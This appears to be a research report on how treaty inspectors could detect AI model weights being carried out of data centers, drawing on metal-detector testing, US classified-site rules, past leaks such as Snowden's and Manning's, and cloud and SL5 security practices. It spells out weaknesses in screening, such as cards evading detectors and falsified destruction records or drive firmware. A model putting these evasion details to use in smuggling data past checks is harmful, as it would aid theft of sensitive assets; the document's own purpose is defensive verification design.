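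People may worry more about millimetre waves than the evidence warrants. Bristol Airport's *Security scanner guide for passengers* explains that the scanners emit many times less electromagnetic radiation than a mobile phone and that studies have found no known health effects at these levels. The privacy concern was more serious with early scanners, which showed staff an image of the passenger's body. Airport scanners now usually show a generic figure with a mark where the software has found something. An X-ray image of a worker is harder to anonymise this way because the operator has to look at the image itself to decide what it shows.

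All of these machines work best as a first step, to help guards decide whom to search more closely. The NRC's 2015 guide puts the doorway monitor first, the hand-held monitor second and the physical search third. To find memory cards, guards would have to rely more on the physical search. A guard who checks someone's pockets and bag can recognise a card that the doorway monitor missed, but this takes longer and is the part that people mind most.

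### A test that inspectors could run themselves

British security advice is to decide first what a search must detect, which NPSA's *Search and screening* lists among the main questions for any organisation. It also notes that screening is easiest at the entrance. Professional Security's *Checkpoint screening guide*, which summarises official guidance from 2014, says that exit searches can reduce the unauthorised removal of data and deter people from trying. A machine that would probably miss a memory card may still deter a nervous employee. It is less likely to deter a courier who works for the host, because the host can buy the same machine and test it.

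A treaty body that wanted an actual detection rate could borrow the NRC's test procedure and replace the 100 grams of metal with a memory card. Under Guide 5.7, a member of the security staff walks through the metal detector 30 times with the test object. If the machine detects it every time, the tester can be 95% confident that the true detection rate is at least 90%. The reasoning is that a machine with a lower rate would be unlikely to succeed 30 times in a row. In general, after *n* successes in *n* attempts:

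*lowest plausible detection rate = 0.05^(1/n)*

This gives 90.5% for 30 attempts with no misses and 95% for 59. One missed card in 40 attempts would give 88.7%, which the NRC still accepts as about 90%. At most doorways, even 59 attempts would take less than an hour.

Showing with the same confidence that a machine wrongly stops no more than 1% of people would take more test walks, about 300 without a single alarm. The people walking through should be technicians in their ordinary clothes at the end of a shift, because volunteers without keys, belts or wedding rings would make the false alarm rate look lower than it is. The NRC also recommends a quick test at the start of each shift and a full one every three months. In a challenge inspection the quick test would matter more, because the host's own staff may set the sensitivity.

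## How do classified sites keep data from leaving in pockets?

Sites that handle government secrets have dealt with small storage media for much longer than AI companies have. American sites check some bags at the exit and keep most personal electronics out of their most sensitive rooms. They still had a series of embarrassing losses between 2000 and 2016, and the government increasingly turned to controlling the computers and disks that the data came from.

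### Random checks of bags

Private contractors do much of the US government's classified work. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) turned the security manual for these companies into a federal regulation. The current text, in eCFR's *Safeguarding classified information*, requires any contractor that stores classified material to have a system that deters and detects its unauthorised removal. At the exits, the contractor has to:

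- post notices that people who enter or leave are subject to inspection, unless they are very unlikely to have had access to classified material;
- limit inspections to buildings or areas where classified work takes place;
- decide how thorough and frequent the inspections are, in line with its contracts and "operational efficiency", with random sampling allowed;
- authorise people who have a legitimate reason to carry classified material out;
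- take legal advice when it draws up the procedures.

The regulation sets no minimum number of checks, whereas a plant that handles weapons-usable nuclear material must search everyone at least twice as they leave the area. A contractor may skip exit checks if technical means can reasonably prevent removal. The regulation's only example is an intrusion detection system, an odd choice because such systems mainly detect people breaking in.

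It's also unclear how closely guards should look. The notices must warn people about "an inspection of their personal", with the noun missing. The old manual had "personal effects" here. It also exempted contractors from having to inspect wallets, change purses, clothing, cosmetic cases and similarly personal objects. The regulation drops this exemption but doesn't require guards to inspect these items either, and any of them could hold a microSD card.

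Random checks work best against someone who carries things out again and again. If guards check a share *s* of the people leaving, and find the hidden item in a share *d* of those checks, the chance of catching someone within *n* trips is:

*1 − (1 − s × d)ⁿ*

Suppose guards search one person in 20, and a search finds a hidden card half the time. They have a 2.5% chance of catching someone who carries a card out once and a 92% chance of catching someone who does it 100 times. A courier with an AI model's weights needs only one trip, so his chance of being caught is 2.5%. Searching everyone would raise it to 50%, and only a more thorough search could raise it further.

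### Rooms without phones

The strictest American rules apply to two kinds of room. A sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) is for intelligence that the government restricts even among people with a Top Secret clearance. A special access program facility is the equivalent for especially sensitive programs, such as secret weapons development.

For SCIFs, the *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec* sorts portable devices by risk. Calculators and receive-only pagers are low-risk because they can't record or transmit. Tablets and voice-only mobile phones are medium-risk because their recording and transmitting features can be physically disabled. Smartphones and cameras are high-risk. Only low-risk devices may enter, so security staff must first modify any other device to make it low-risk. Anyone who brings in a modified device must sign an agreement that the government may seize and examine it.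 The specification also requires procedures for bringing storage media in or out, and allows guards to screen visitors, staff and their belongings.

Special access programs have similar rules. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) requires procedures for inspecting belongings and vehicles at entrances and exits, and lawyers must review these procedures in advance. The manual also bans most devices that store, record or transmit information. Staff may bring in car key fobs, and step counters that have no camera, microphone, Wi-Fi or mobile connection and don't let the wearer save files.

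Medical devices are harder to ban. The Department of Defense's *DoD Special Access Program (SAP) Security Manual* (2015) exempted hearing aids, pacemakers and other devices that people need for their health. Under the 2025 manual, officials review medical devices part by part, so they can admit a glucose sensor but refuse the smartphone that displays its readings. They must consult lawyers and personnel staff before they refuse any medical device.

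Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons, gives the wording of its security signs in the security chapter of its engineering standards, LANL (2026). One sign warns that guards may inspect packages, vehicles and hand-carried items. Another, for areas that hold classified material, bans phones, cameras, two-way radios and "other personal electronics".

A ban on devices makes exit checks more useful. If nobody may bring a private memory card into the room, a guard who finds one doesn't need to know what is on it, because carrying the card is itself a violation. This would work less well in a data hall, where technicians handle drives as part of their job.

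### Three scandals at Los Alamos

#### Two hard drives behind a copier, 2000

In May 2000, as a wildfire approached Los Alamos, staff went to a vault to secure two hard drives and found them missing. The drives were each about the size of a pack of cards and held nuclear weapons data for an emergency team that would respond to a terrorist's bomb. The laboratory took more than three weeks to tell its owner, the Energy Department. In mid-June the drives turned up behind a photocopier, in an area that searchers had already checked.

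About two dozen people could enter the vault unescorted, and they didn't have to sign for the drives. The data were classified Secret, and in the early 1990s the government had stopped requiring item-by-item accounts of most Secret material. Investigators therefore had no record of who had last used the drives. They found no evidence of spying, but never established how the drives got behind the copier or whether the drives had ever left the building.

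The Energy Department then tightened access to vaults and resumed formal accounting of such drives. Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, two former members of Congress who reviewed the affair for the government, reported in September 2000 that the investigation had badly hurt morale at the laboratory.

#### Two disks that never existed, 2004

Stricter tracking of classified media led to a different kind of crisis at Los Alamos. In July 2004 the laboratory found that two classified disks on its inventory were missing. Its director, Peter Nanos, suspended classified work and then nearly all other work, partly because a laser had just injured a student's eye. The Energy Department also halted work with classified removable media at its other sites. Some activities at Los Alamos did not restart until early 2005.

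In January 2005 the department announced that the two disks had never existed. Staff had only entered bar codes for them in the inventory. The department still cut the University of California's fee for managing the laboratory by about $5.8 million because of its poor control of classified media and other failings. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reported that the laboratory estimated the cost of the shutdown at $121 million, while the agency overseeing the laboratory estimated it at as much as $370 million.

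A search could not have cleared the laboratory, because no search can find a disk that doesn't exist. Investigators had to work out how the false entries had got into the inventory. Such errors are likely in any large inventory:

*expected false losses = number of items × share of entries that are wrong*

An honest site with 50,000 items on its inventory and one wrong entry in 10,000 would appear to have lost five disks. Clearing up such an error can take longer than an inspection lasts. The investigation at Los Alamos took about six months, while a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention lasts 84 hours once the team is inside.

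Hash commitments would avoid this mistake because staff can compute a hash only from an actual file, whereas they can print a bar code before a disk exists. A similar problem could still arise if a developer registered a temporary file that its software later routinely deleted.

Los Alamos responded partly by reducing the number of items it had to count. It moved classified media into central libraries with trained custodians. By 2008 it had cut its stock of accountable media from tens of thousands of items to fewer than 5,000, according to the GAO. Two months before the disks seemed to go missing, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham had also announced a department plan to replace classified desktop computers with workstations that had no drives of their own.

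#### Flash drives in a mobile home, 2006

In October 2006, police answering a call about a disturbance at a mobile home in Los Alamos found classified documents on paper and on flash drives. The resident, Jessica Quintana, had worked for a contractor that scanned old documents for the laboratory. She said she had fallen behind and wanted to catch up at home. She pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received probation.

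The laboratory's random exit checks had missed both the paper and the flash drives. The inventory could not reveal the problem either, because it covered only official media. The Energy Department's inspector general, Gregory Friedman, found that the main weakness was at the computers. The laboratory had not disabled some ports that staff could use to copy classified files, and it had left the computer racks unlocked. Some people also had access to classified machines they were not entitled to use.

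After this, the laboratory locked its racks and closed off the ports. The Energy Department ordered further improvements in 2007 and proposed fines of $3.3 million against the laboratory's former and new managers.

### Manning, Snowden and Martin

#### A music disc and a camera card, 2010

Chelsea Manning was a US Army intelligence analyst at a base in Iraq. The Defense Department had banned flash drives in late 2008, after malicious software spread from them to its classified networks. It left CD burners working because units in the field used discs to move data from one network to another. In the SCIF where Manning worked, soldiers routinely brought in discs with music and films.

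Manning told her court-martial in 2013 how she had taken nearly half a million reports from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. She burned them to a disc, copied them to her own laptop and put them on a memory card for her camera. She took the card to the United States on leave and sent the files to WikiLeaks from there. Later she took more than 250,000 diplomatic cables. In an online chat that the prosecution used at trial, she described bringing in a rewritable disc labelled as Lady Gaga's music, erasing the songs and saving files in their place.

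The flash drive ban did not cover discs, which could be used to copy the same data. Guards would have had little reason to stop an analyst carrying a music disc, since so many soldiers had them.

In March 2011 Pentagon officials told a Senate committee that about 88% of the computers on the main classified network could no longer write to removable media. The rest kept the ability because units needed it, under controls that included designated machines where two people had to be present. The department was also installing software that reported attempts to write to a disc or drive.

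Closing the fast ports and leaving only a CD burner would be a much greater obstacle to copying an AI model than to copying the cables. All the cables together took up less than 2 GB, while the weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 TB. A CD holds about 700 MB, so copying the weights would take more than 2,200 discs.

#### Memory cards in a Rubik's Cube, 2013

Edward Snowden worked for contractors at a National Security Agency (NSA) site in Hawaii, mostly as a system administrator. The flash drive ban had exceptions for people who needed removable media to maintain the systems, and administrators could access far more files than ordinary users. The House intelligence committee concluded in 2016 that Snowden had taken about 1.5 million documents, though his supporters dispute this figure.

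In his 2019 memoir, *Permanent Record*, Edward Snowden wrote that he copied files onto small memory cards because they contain so little metal that they rarely set off detectors. He said he had carried cards past the guards in his sock, in his cheek and under a coloured square of a Rubik's Cube. Nobody has independently confirmed his account, but it is consistent with the limits of metal detectors.

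In June 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency was introducing a two-person rule for system administrators. The agency also planned to lock its server racks and reduce the number of people who could move data with removable media.

The Defense Department's inspector general reported in August 2016 that several of these reforms were incomplete. The NSA had not consistently locked its server racks or meaningfully reduced the number of people with special access. It could not show how many people had that access at the start, because the spreadsheet listing them had become corrupted.

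#### Twenty years of documents, 2016

In the same month, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, at his home in Maryland. According to court filings, investigators seized about 50 TB of data and six boxes of papers from places including his house, a shed and his car. Much of this material, but not all of it, was classified. He had been taking material since the late 1990s while working for several companies at different agencies. Prosecutors did not show that he had passed any of it to anyone. He pleaded guilty in 2019 and received a nine-year sentence.

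Martin had a clearance and a legitimate reason to see classified material, so the main controls on him were random exit checks and the agencies' trust. If he had carried something out once a month for 18 years, or 216 times, with a 1% chance of discovery each time, guards would have had an 89% chance of catching him at some point. His chance of discovery per trip was therefore probably below 1%, unless he made far fewer trips. One case can't show how well exit checks usually work, because thieves who are caught early rarely become well known.

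Martin's arrest led to no single reform comparable to the restrictions that followed Manning's, and the NSA mostly continued its changes from 2013. Those changes were still incomplete in 2018, when the agency's inspector general reported that the NSA had not properly applied two-person access to data centers and equipment rooms. Staff had also failed to scan some removable media for viruses.

### Controlling the copy instead of the courier

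The reforms after these cases relied much less on searching people. Most of them made it harder to create an unauthorised copy or easier to notice one. Each has a different gap:

| Control | What it does | How a copy can still get out |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled ports | A private drive won't work when someone plugs it in | Staff overlook a port, or an administrator turns one back on |
| Workstations without drives | Files stay on central servers | Staff in the server room can still reach the drives there |
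| Numbered and inventoried media | The loss of an official disk shows up | A private disk was never on the list |
| Two-person rule for copying | One dishonest employee can't make a copy alone | Both people cooperate |

Under the Department of Defense's 2025 manual for special access programs, staff must log all storage media, whatever their classification, give each item a tracking number, and record when it enters or leaves the facility. They must also count all media once a year. For accountable classified items, the person in charge of the records does the count with someone who has no stake in the result, and they must look at each item. A site with a very large stock can ask for permission to count only a representative share.

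The eCFR rules for ordinary contractors focus on Top Secret material. Contractors number each item, issue a receipt when it moves and take an inventory every year. Two people carry out any destruction, and the contractor keeps the destruction records for two years.

Both sets of rules exempt electronic files on an approved classified computer system from being numbered or counted one by one. This is practical, since a single system can hold millions of files, but it means the inventory covers the disks and not what is on them. Because the count is annual, a disk that disappears the day after one count might go unnoticed for almost a year, so inspectors at an AI site would want a new count when they arrived.

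Keeping a list accurate is difficult even for an organisation with a strong interest in doing so. The Defense Department Inspector General's *Audit of Cybersecurity of DoD Classified Mobile Devices* (2024) found that parts of the department had incomplete or inaccurate records of the mobile devices they used for classified work. The audit made 40 recommendations on the devices' security.

These controls protect an owner from its own staff. A host that wants a copy to leave can reopen the ports it closed and choose both people for the two-person rule. Inspectors could rely on the controls only if they could check for themselves that the ports were closed and the list of media was complete. They would have to go inside to check, and they might not get in until days after the host received notice.

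### The 2023 order to detect devices

The Pentagon's latest large effort targets electronic devices in secure rooms. In April 2023 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a review of security procedures. Prosecutors had just accused Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old member of the Air National Guard, of posting classified documents in a Discord chatroom, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. In new guidance issued on June 30, Austin told all the department's SCIFs and special access program facilities to "program for" systems to detect electronic devices by September 30, 2024, according to Military Embedded Systems' *New security standards for electronic device detection* (2024).

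In Pentagon usage, to program for something generally means to put it into spending plans, so the deadline may have been for planning the systems rather than having them at every door. Almost two months after the deadline, Military Embedded Systems was still asking whether facilities were ready.

The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a count of the rooms that had detectors by 2025 or 2026, and the written rules don't suggest that all of them did. The 2021 SCIF specification lists phone and transmitter detectors as an optional part of a facility's program for managing devices. The Department of Defense's January 2025 manual came out after the deadline, but its sections on exit inspections and electronic devices don't mention detectors.

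In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence required all SCIFs and special access program facilities in the United States to meet the current construction standard by the end of 2028, according to the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026). The article puts the number of private-sector secure areas of all kinds at over ten thousand. The lawyers Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore write in *Leasing SCIF Space* (2025) that the latest changes to the standard are the largest since 2010. They expect many existing SCIFs, if not most, to need a complete rebuild to add shielding against radio signals.

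Shielding and phone detectors guard against devices that transmit from inside the room. A memory card sends no signal, so shielding has no effect on it and a detector that picks up transmissions can't find it. Such detectors would probably not have stopped Teixeira either. According to court records, he first typed out classified text and later took printed documents home to photograph them, because he feared being caught copying at work.

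## What do AI data centers already do about drives and devices?

Cloud companies have a commercial reason to control what leaves their buildings, because few customers would store files with a company whose technicians could steal them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all track their drives and have described metal detectors at the data hall. Their published accounts are partly advertising, and none includes a detection rate.

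### Screening at the data hall door

At Microsoft's data centers, everyone passes through full-body metal detection before entering the data hall and again on the way out. Only approved devices may go in, and cameras cover the front and back of every server rack. People go through a final checkpoint to leave the building. In a blog post, Microsoft calls this an "additional security scan" without explaining what it is meant to detect.

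Google also uses metal detection, according to its security overview, last updated in June 2024. When it puts servers in another company's building, it installs its own metal detectors, cameras and biometric readers in addition to the landlord's security. An inspector at such a site might be able to compare Google's entry records with the landlord's.

According to a Google white paper, the metal detectors and cameras help make sure no equipment leaves the data hall without authorisation. A detector could reliably detect server hard drives, which weigh around 700 grams each, and still miss a memory card.

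Amazon used to describe its data center screening in more detail than it does now. Darrow (2015) reported in *Think your data center is more secure than the cloud?* that Jerry Hunter, then a vice president at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, told a conference that the data hall doors had metal detectors and that nothing could pass without setting off an alarm. According to AWS's current description, *Data Center Controls*, staff must badge out of server rooms as well as in, and an alarm sounds if someone leaves without doing so. AWS mentions "detection systems" at the building entrances but not metal detectors. It may still use them, since companies have good reasons not to publish security details.

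A building's layout also affects how many people need screening. Britain's NPSA suggests putting building services equipment outside the data hall so that fewer technicians have to go in.

### Buildings with outside tenants

Companies that rent out space for other companies' servers publish looser rules, probably because the tenants own the equipment and need to move it in and out. Under Equinix's *Platform Security* rules, guards may search hand-carried bags as far as the law permits. Anyone who removes equipment must have it listed on a service ticket, unless they brought it in the same day. This exception is practical for tools and laptops, but it would also cover a drive that someone brought in empty and filled with data before leaving.

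A tenant can also authorise people to remove hardware without a ticket. Under Equinix's forum notice *Other operational changes* (2026), customers must submit a ticket to remove equipment, and a guard will check it. It isn't clear whether the new rule ended the earlier arrangement. Inspectors would want to know, because without tickets the landlord may have no list of what left.

QTS's *Data Center Rules and Regulations*, updated in September 2025, require all equipment to enter and leave through the receiving department, but personal items such as laptops may come in through the front entrance. The rules don't provide for searches of people or bags. Tenants must encrypt any data on equipment they ship to the site. This protects the data from theft, but an inspector also couldn't read those drives without the tenant's help.

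EdgeCore, another landlord, accepts deliveries without verifying what is in the boxes. Its published rules, last updated in March 2025, don't mention searches of people either.

These are general rules for all tenants, and an AI company that leases a whole building may have much stricter ones. CoreWeave rents out computing power for AI and lists OpenAI and Mistral among its customers. Its security page describes biometric checks, locked cabinets and cameras at every access point. The page doesn't cover exit screening or the disposal of drives, but it is written for customers and is unlikely to list every control.

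### A drive's path from barcode to shredder

Google has published the most detail about what happens to a server drive. The steps below come from its security overview, an employee's account of a data center visit (Wong 2020, *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center*), and a report by the trade site ServeTheHome.

1. **Arrival:** The drive gets a barcode or asset tag. Staff scan it when they install the drive and at later stages until they take it out of use.
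2. **Use:** Google's storage software encrypts user data before writing it to the drive.
3. **Failure:** If the drive fails a performance test, staff remove it from the inventory. Drives for destruction go into a separate room through a two-way locker, so only the people who work in that room can get at them.
4. **Erasure:** Software overwrites the data with zeros, and two independent checks confirm that the drive is clean.
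5. **Exit:** A clean drive may leave Google's custody. Staff shred any drive that fails the erasure process on site.

Amazon's rule in 2015 was simpler. Hunter said the company didn't return broken disks to the manufacturer, even under warranty, and that disks left its data centers only as "confetti". AWS's *Data Layer* now refers to the techniques in NIST's guidelines for cleaning storage media, which include erasure as well as destruction, so intact drives may leave Amazon's sites too.

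With records like these, inspectors could check whether the numbers add up:

*drives received = drives in servers + spares + drives released + drives destroyed*

A shortfall would mean that an official drive was missing. The count of destroyed drives is the weak point in the sum, because shredded metal has no readable barcode. A host could record a drive as destroyed but give it to a courier, and inspectors would need video of the shredding to disprove the record. The sum also leaves out private memory cards.

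Erased drives are fairly easy to check at the gate, because they should contain only zeros. Suppose someone left the 1.56 TB of Kimi K3's weights on a 20 TB drive and filled the rest with zeros. The weights would take up about 8% of the drive, so reading it at 37 random positions would have a 95% chance of finding them. The check works only if the drive returns its actual contents. A host could alter the drive's built-in software to return zeros instead, so inspectors might prefer to have suspicious drives shredded.

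### What else the records would show

Server logs are the record most likely to reveal a private memory card. In a document about protecting machines from people with physical access, last updated in May 2024, Google says it removes or disables exposed ports and locks down the rest. Software on each machine also reports events such as login attempts, opened enclosures and inserted devices. If a technician plugged a card reader into a server, the logs should show when and where. They would not show the copying if the host sent the weights over its internal network to an ordinary office computer and copied them to a card there.

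Some of these protections could destroy evidence during an inspection. If Google's systems detect a high-risk combination of events, such as a rack door alarm and the opening of a server's case, the affected software can stop and wipe its sensitive data. An inspector who opened a server without warning might trigger the wipe. A host could also trigger it deliberately and blame the inspector, so the two sides would have to agree on how to disable the wipe before anyone touched a rack.

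Video would help to show who was at a rack when a device went in, but companies don't keep it for long:

| Source | Video | Other records |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | At least 90 days, unless local law differs | Entry and exit logs, period not given |
| Oracle's *Physical and Environmental Security* | 30–90 days | Access logs, 30–90 days |
| Oracle's privacy policy (March 2026) | Incidents: 90 days or until the investigation ends | Visit details, one year |
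| RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* (advice for AI developers) | 90 days | Access logs, 90 days |

A copy that left the site four months before an inspection would probably not appear on any surviving video. Routine deletion would also continue after notice of the inspection unless someone stopped it. A site that keeps 30 days of video would lose the oldest five days during the 120 hours that can pass between notice and entry in a chemical weapons inspection.

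Inspectors would also have far too much footage to watch. Ninety days from one camera is 2,160 hours, so they would have to start from an event in another record, such as a door alarm or an inserted device, and look up the footage from that time.

### Which controls are optional

Special Publication 800-53, from the US standards institute NIST, lists more than a thousand security and privacy controls. It is compulsory for most US federal systems, and many private companies follow it voluntarily or under contract. A companion document sets three baselines, for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. A control outside the baselines is optional unless another rule requires it.

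| Control | What the organisation does | In the high baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| PE-3(2) | Checks at the perimeter for removal of information or components | No |
| PE-3(8) | Installs entry vestibules with interlocking doors | No |
| PE-16 | Authorises and records components that enter or leave | Yes |
| MP-5 | Protects and accounts for storage media in transit | Yes |
| MP-6 | Erases or destroys media before release or disposal | Yes |
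| MP-7 | Restricts or bans chosen types of storage media | Yes |
| SC-7(10) | Prevents data from leaving and tests whether this works | No |
| SC-41 | Disables or removes connection ports | No |

PE-3(2) is the control in the catalogue that comes closest to a search at the gate, but the high baseline does not include it. An organisation that adopts it still decides how often and how thoroughly to check, so a monthly check of a few bags could satisfy it. The controls in the high baseline deal mainly with official equipment, and an operator could meet all of them without checking a technician's pockets.

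The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that the most widely used standards, including SP 800-53, weren't designed for AI training and don't protect checkpoints well enough. Until a dedicated standard exists, it recommends starting from NIST's high baseline and adding to it. An AI company that followed this advice would have exit checks only if it added them.

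### The SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is writing a standard for AI companies that expect attacks by the most capable states. The name stands for Security Level 5, the top level in a 2024 RAND report. In version 0.1, published in March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, set out requirements that companies would need to start on now to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. Several of them affect who and what can leave:

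- **Restricted zones:** All systems with network access to the protected models sit in "Red Zones", windowless where safety codes permit and built to rules based on those for secure US intelligence rooms.
- **Vestibules:** People pass through a small space between two interlocking doors, where sensors check that nobody follows them in.
- **Two people:** Two people with the highest of five levels of company vetting must be present at all times. Anyone with a lower level needs an escort, who logs what they do.
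- **Devices:** Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned.
- **Network:** The network has no outside connections. The weights are in isolated sections called Weight Enclaves, and hardware limits how fast data can leave them.

The draft doesn't set a figure for the speed limit, but the principle is simple:

*maximum speed = size of the weights ÷ shortest acceptable time to steal them*

If copying the weights of Kimi K3 out of the enclave must take at least one year, the outgoing connection has to be limited to about 0.4 megabits per second. That is enough for roughly 12,000 tokens of text a second, so a modest number of researchers could still use the model from outside. It is far too slow for large files, since a 14 TB checkpoint would take about nine years to transfer.

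Companies would therefore have to move large files between enclaves on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of training a model at several sites that exchange gradients (the signals for adjusting the model) once a day on physical media.

### Drives that are supposed to leave

A site that follows the SL5 draft may therefore regularly send out drives for legitimate reasons, presumably under guard. If it sent one a day, as in the example, inspectors who watched the exits for six and a half days would see six or seven, and would have to work out whether any of them contained a prohibited model.

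Inspectors couldn't tell gradients from weights by the amount of data. A full set of gradients contains one number for each parameter, so for a model with one trillion parameters it takes up 2 TB at two bytes each, the same as the weights at that precision. Encryption makes both look like random data. An inspector can check that a drive has been erased by looking for zeros, but has no similar test for an encrypted drive unless the host supplies the key, and the host may have legitimate secrets on the drive.

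Paperwork would help somewhat. The draft recommends that two people approve sensitive operations on protected models, so an official drive should have a serial number, a destination and two named approvers. Inspectors could ask whether the shipment was planned before notice of the inspection and whether the drive arrived. Matching fingerprints of the encrypted contents, taken at both ends, would show that nobody had altered the data on the way, but not what the data was.

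Under exit rules like those for chemical sites, inspectors could ask to examine an official drive with a serial number and two signatures as it left in a company van, but they could not ask to search the driver's pockets.

### What the draft leaves out

The SL5 draft doesn't include exit searches of people or any of NIST's controls on storage media. This doesn't necessarily mean they were rejected. The draft, version 0.1, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chip designs, while a company can hire guards and buy metal detectors in months. The full standard will build on government baselines that include media controls, and the rules for intelligence facilities already allow guards to screen people's belongings.

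As written, though, the ban on devices doesn't cover memory cards, which aren't wireless devices, cameras or microphones. The vestibules would be a convenient place to look for cards, since they could hold people while guards searched them, but the draft uses the vestibules to stop people from getting in.

AI companies have adopted parts of this approach. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, an early version of the SL5 speed limit. Its security standard at the time did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had introduced fingerprint checks in parts of its offices and increased physical security at its data centers. Fingerprint checks don't control what people take out. Senior security staff from both companies contributed to the SL5 draft, though Thiergart and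 colleagues note that this doesn't imply endorsement.

### When the operator is the suspect

Under the SL5 draft, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify that its Red Zones meet the standard. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. A company that only wants to stop thieves has a reason to certify honestly, because it would bear the loss if the controls failed, but a company hiding a prohibited model has a reason to certify falsely.

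Outside auditors only partly solve this problem. AWS says external auditors check it against more than 2,600 requirements a year, and that they may watch camera feeds and interview staff about media disposal. Such audits can show that a company normally follows its procedures, but they are much less likely to catch a single exception that management has ordered.

An operator that wants a drive to leave can register it, have it approved and log the shipment correctly, and the records will look the same as those for a legitimate transfer. A landlord's records are harder for an AI company to falsify than its own, but the inspected state could order both companies to change their records.

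## What screening could inspectors ask for?

An operator's records can't rule out an exception that the operator approved, so inspectors would want to watch at least some of the screening themselves. Because the host would decide how much they saw, inspectors should bring a list of requests, starting with those a host would find hard to refuse.

### Six requests, from mild to intrusive

No treaty lists the screening measures that inspectors could ask for. The ladder below is a suggestion that combines practices from chemical weapons inspections, nuclear sites, classified sites and defence contractors.

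| Request | What it would catch | What the host must provide | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A log of everyone who leaves | No cards, but it shows whom to ask later | Badge records and a place to film from | Exit logs in chemical weapons inspections |
| 2. Lockers for personal devices | Phones and laptops that could store files | Lockers outside the data hall and a rule to use them | Secure rooms for US intelligence |
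| 3. The host's normal exit screening, with inspectors watching | Server drives and some thieves | A view of the checkpoint and permission to test it | A nuclear laboratory in Japan |
| 4. Random selection by inspectors | A share of all couriers, including the host's own | Staff who step aside when picked | Random bag checks at US defence contractors |
| 5. Screening of everyone who was in the data halls | Most larger media, some cards | Door records and a separate exit lane | US plants with weapons-usable nuclear material |
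| 6. A hand search after an alarm | Many cards, if guards are thorough | Trained guards and a private room | The same nuclear plants |

A log of names, times and bags is useful only once inspectors get inside and can compare it with the server logs. If someone plugged a card reader into a server at 14:10 and only two technicians left in the next hour, the inspectors have two people to talk to instead of 100.

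Keeping staff phones in lockers makes every later check easier, as device bans do in secure rooms. The first day is harder because dozens of phones are already inside. Inspectors could ask the host to lock those phones away until the inspection ends, but people need them to get home and reach their families. It would be more realistic to record the phones, let staff leave with them, and keep phones out of the data halls from then on. Someone could still carry out a large model's weights on that first day, because some phones have enough storage to hold them.

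#### Watching the host's guards

Inspectors can learn something from a checkpoint that others run. *The Expected Performance and Benefits of an Advanced Containment and Surveillance System* (Kuroi and Mukaiyama, 1981) describes a walk-through portal that Japan's atomic energy institute, JAERI, developed for IAEA safeguards at an experimental nuclear facility. Its metal detector could find a single plate of nuclear fuel, two inches square and a sixteenth of an inch thick, at any angle. The plate was solid metal and had about 25 times the volume of a microSD card, so the portal would not have been much use for finding cards.

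The arrangement for checking the portal is a more useful model. The operator owned the equipment, so the IAEA needed a way to tell whether it could trust the readings. *Authentication system for the JAERI Fast Critical Facility* describes the system that the IAEA, JAERI and the American laboratory Sandia installed for this purpose. Additional controllers collected data from the portal and tested its sensors at random times between IAEA inspections.

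An AI inspectorate could do this more simply by sending an inspector through the host's checkpoint with a test card at times the guards don't know in advance.

A more recent precedent comes from nuclear disarmament exercises that France and Germany led in September 2019 and April 2022, which simulated the dismantlement of a nuclear warhead. Inspectors can't be in the room during dismantlement, so the exercises tested ways to ensure that nobody diverted nuclear material, according to the website Hiroshima for Peace. In 2022 the host's team carried out the checks at the inspectors' request, including radiation checks on its own staff as they left the area. Although the host had no real warhead to hide, the procedure let inspectors decide what the host checked without touching anyone themselves.

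#### Letting inspectors choose

The host may worry that inspectors will single out its best engineers for searches, and inspectors may worry that the host knows in advance whom they will pick. A simple random draw solves both problems. To select one person in five, an inspector and a guard each write a number from 0 to 4 on a slip of paper for each person leaving, turn the slips over together and add the numbers. If the total is 0 or 5, the guard searches the person. As long as one of the two picks numbers at random, the other can't influence the result.

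The draw should take place after the person has gone through a one-way door. Otherwise, a courier who is selected for screening can turn back and drop the memory card down a drain.

Screening everyone who was in the data halls means that selection doesn't depend on chance, but it covers the wrong people if the host has sent the files over its internal network and copied them in an office. If inspectors have to choose between this and random selection across the whole site, random selection is probably better when they suspect the operator, and screening the data hall staff is probably better when they suspect a thief.

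### The odds of catching a card

The odds follow the same formula as for random bag checks at classified sites, with *s* as the share of people searched, *d* as the chance that a search finds a hidden card, and *k* as the number of times someone carries one out:

*chance of catching at least one carry = 1 − (1 − s × d)ᵏ*

With *s* at 0.2 and *d* at 0.5, the guards have a 10% chance of catching a single carry and a 65% chance of catching at least one of ten. In the table, *d* stays at 0.5 and the share searched varies.

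| Share of leavers searched | One carry | Three carries | Ten carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 7% | 22% |
| 20% | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 50% | 25% | 58% | 94% |
| 100% | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |

The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and is probably too high for a metal detector alone. If a search had only a 10% chance of finding a card, searching a fifth of the staff leaving would catch a single attempt to carry one out 2% of the time, and at least one of ten attempts 18% of the time.

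Besides having better odds against repeated theft, random checks can limit the loss. Catching a thief on his fifth trip still protects whatever he would have taken on the sixth, whereas catching someone after a model's weights are out is too late to protect them.

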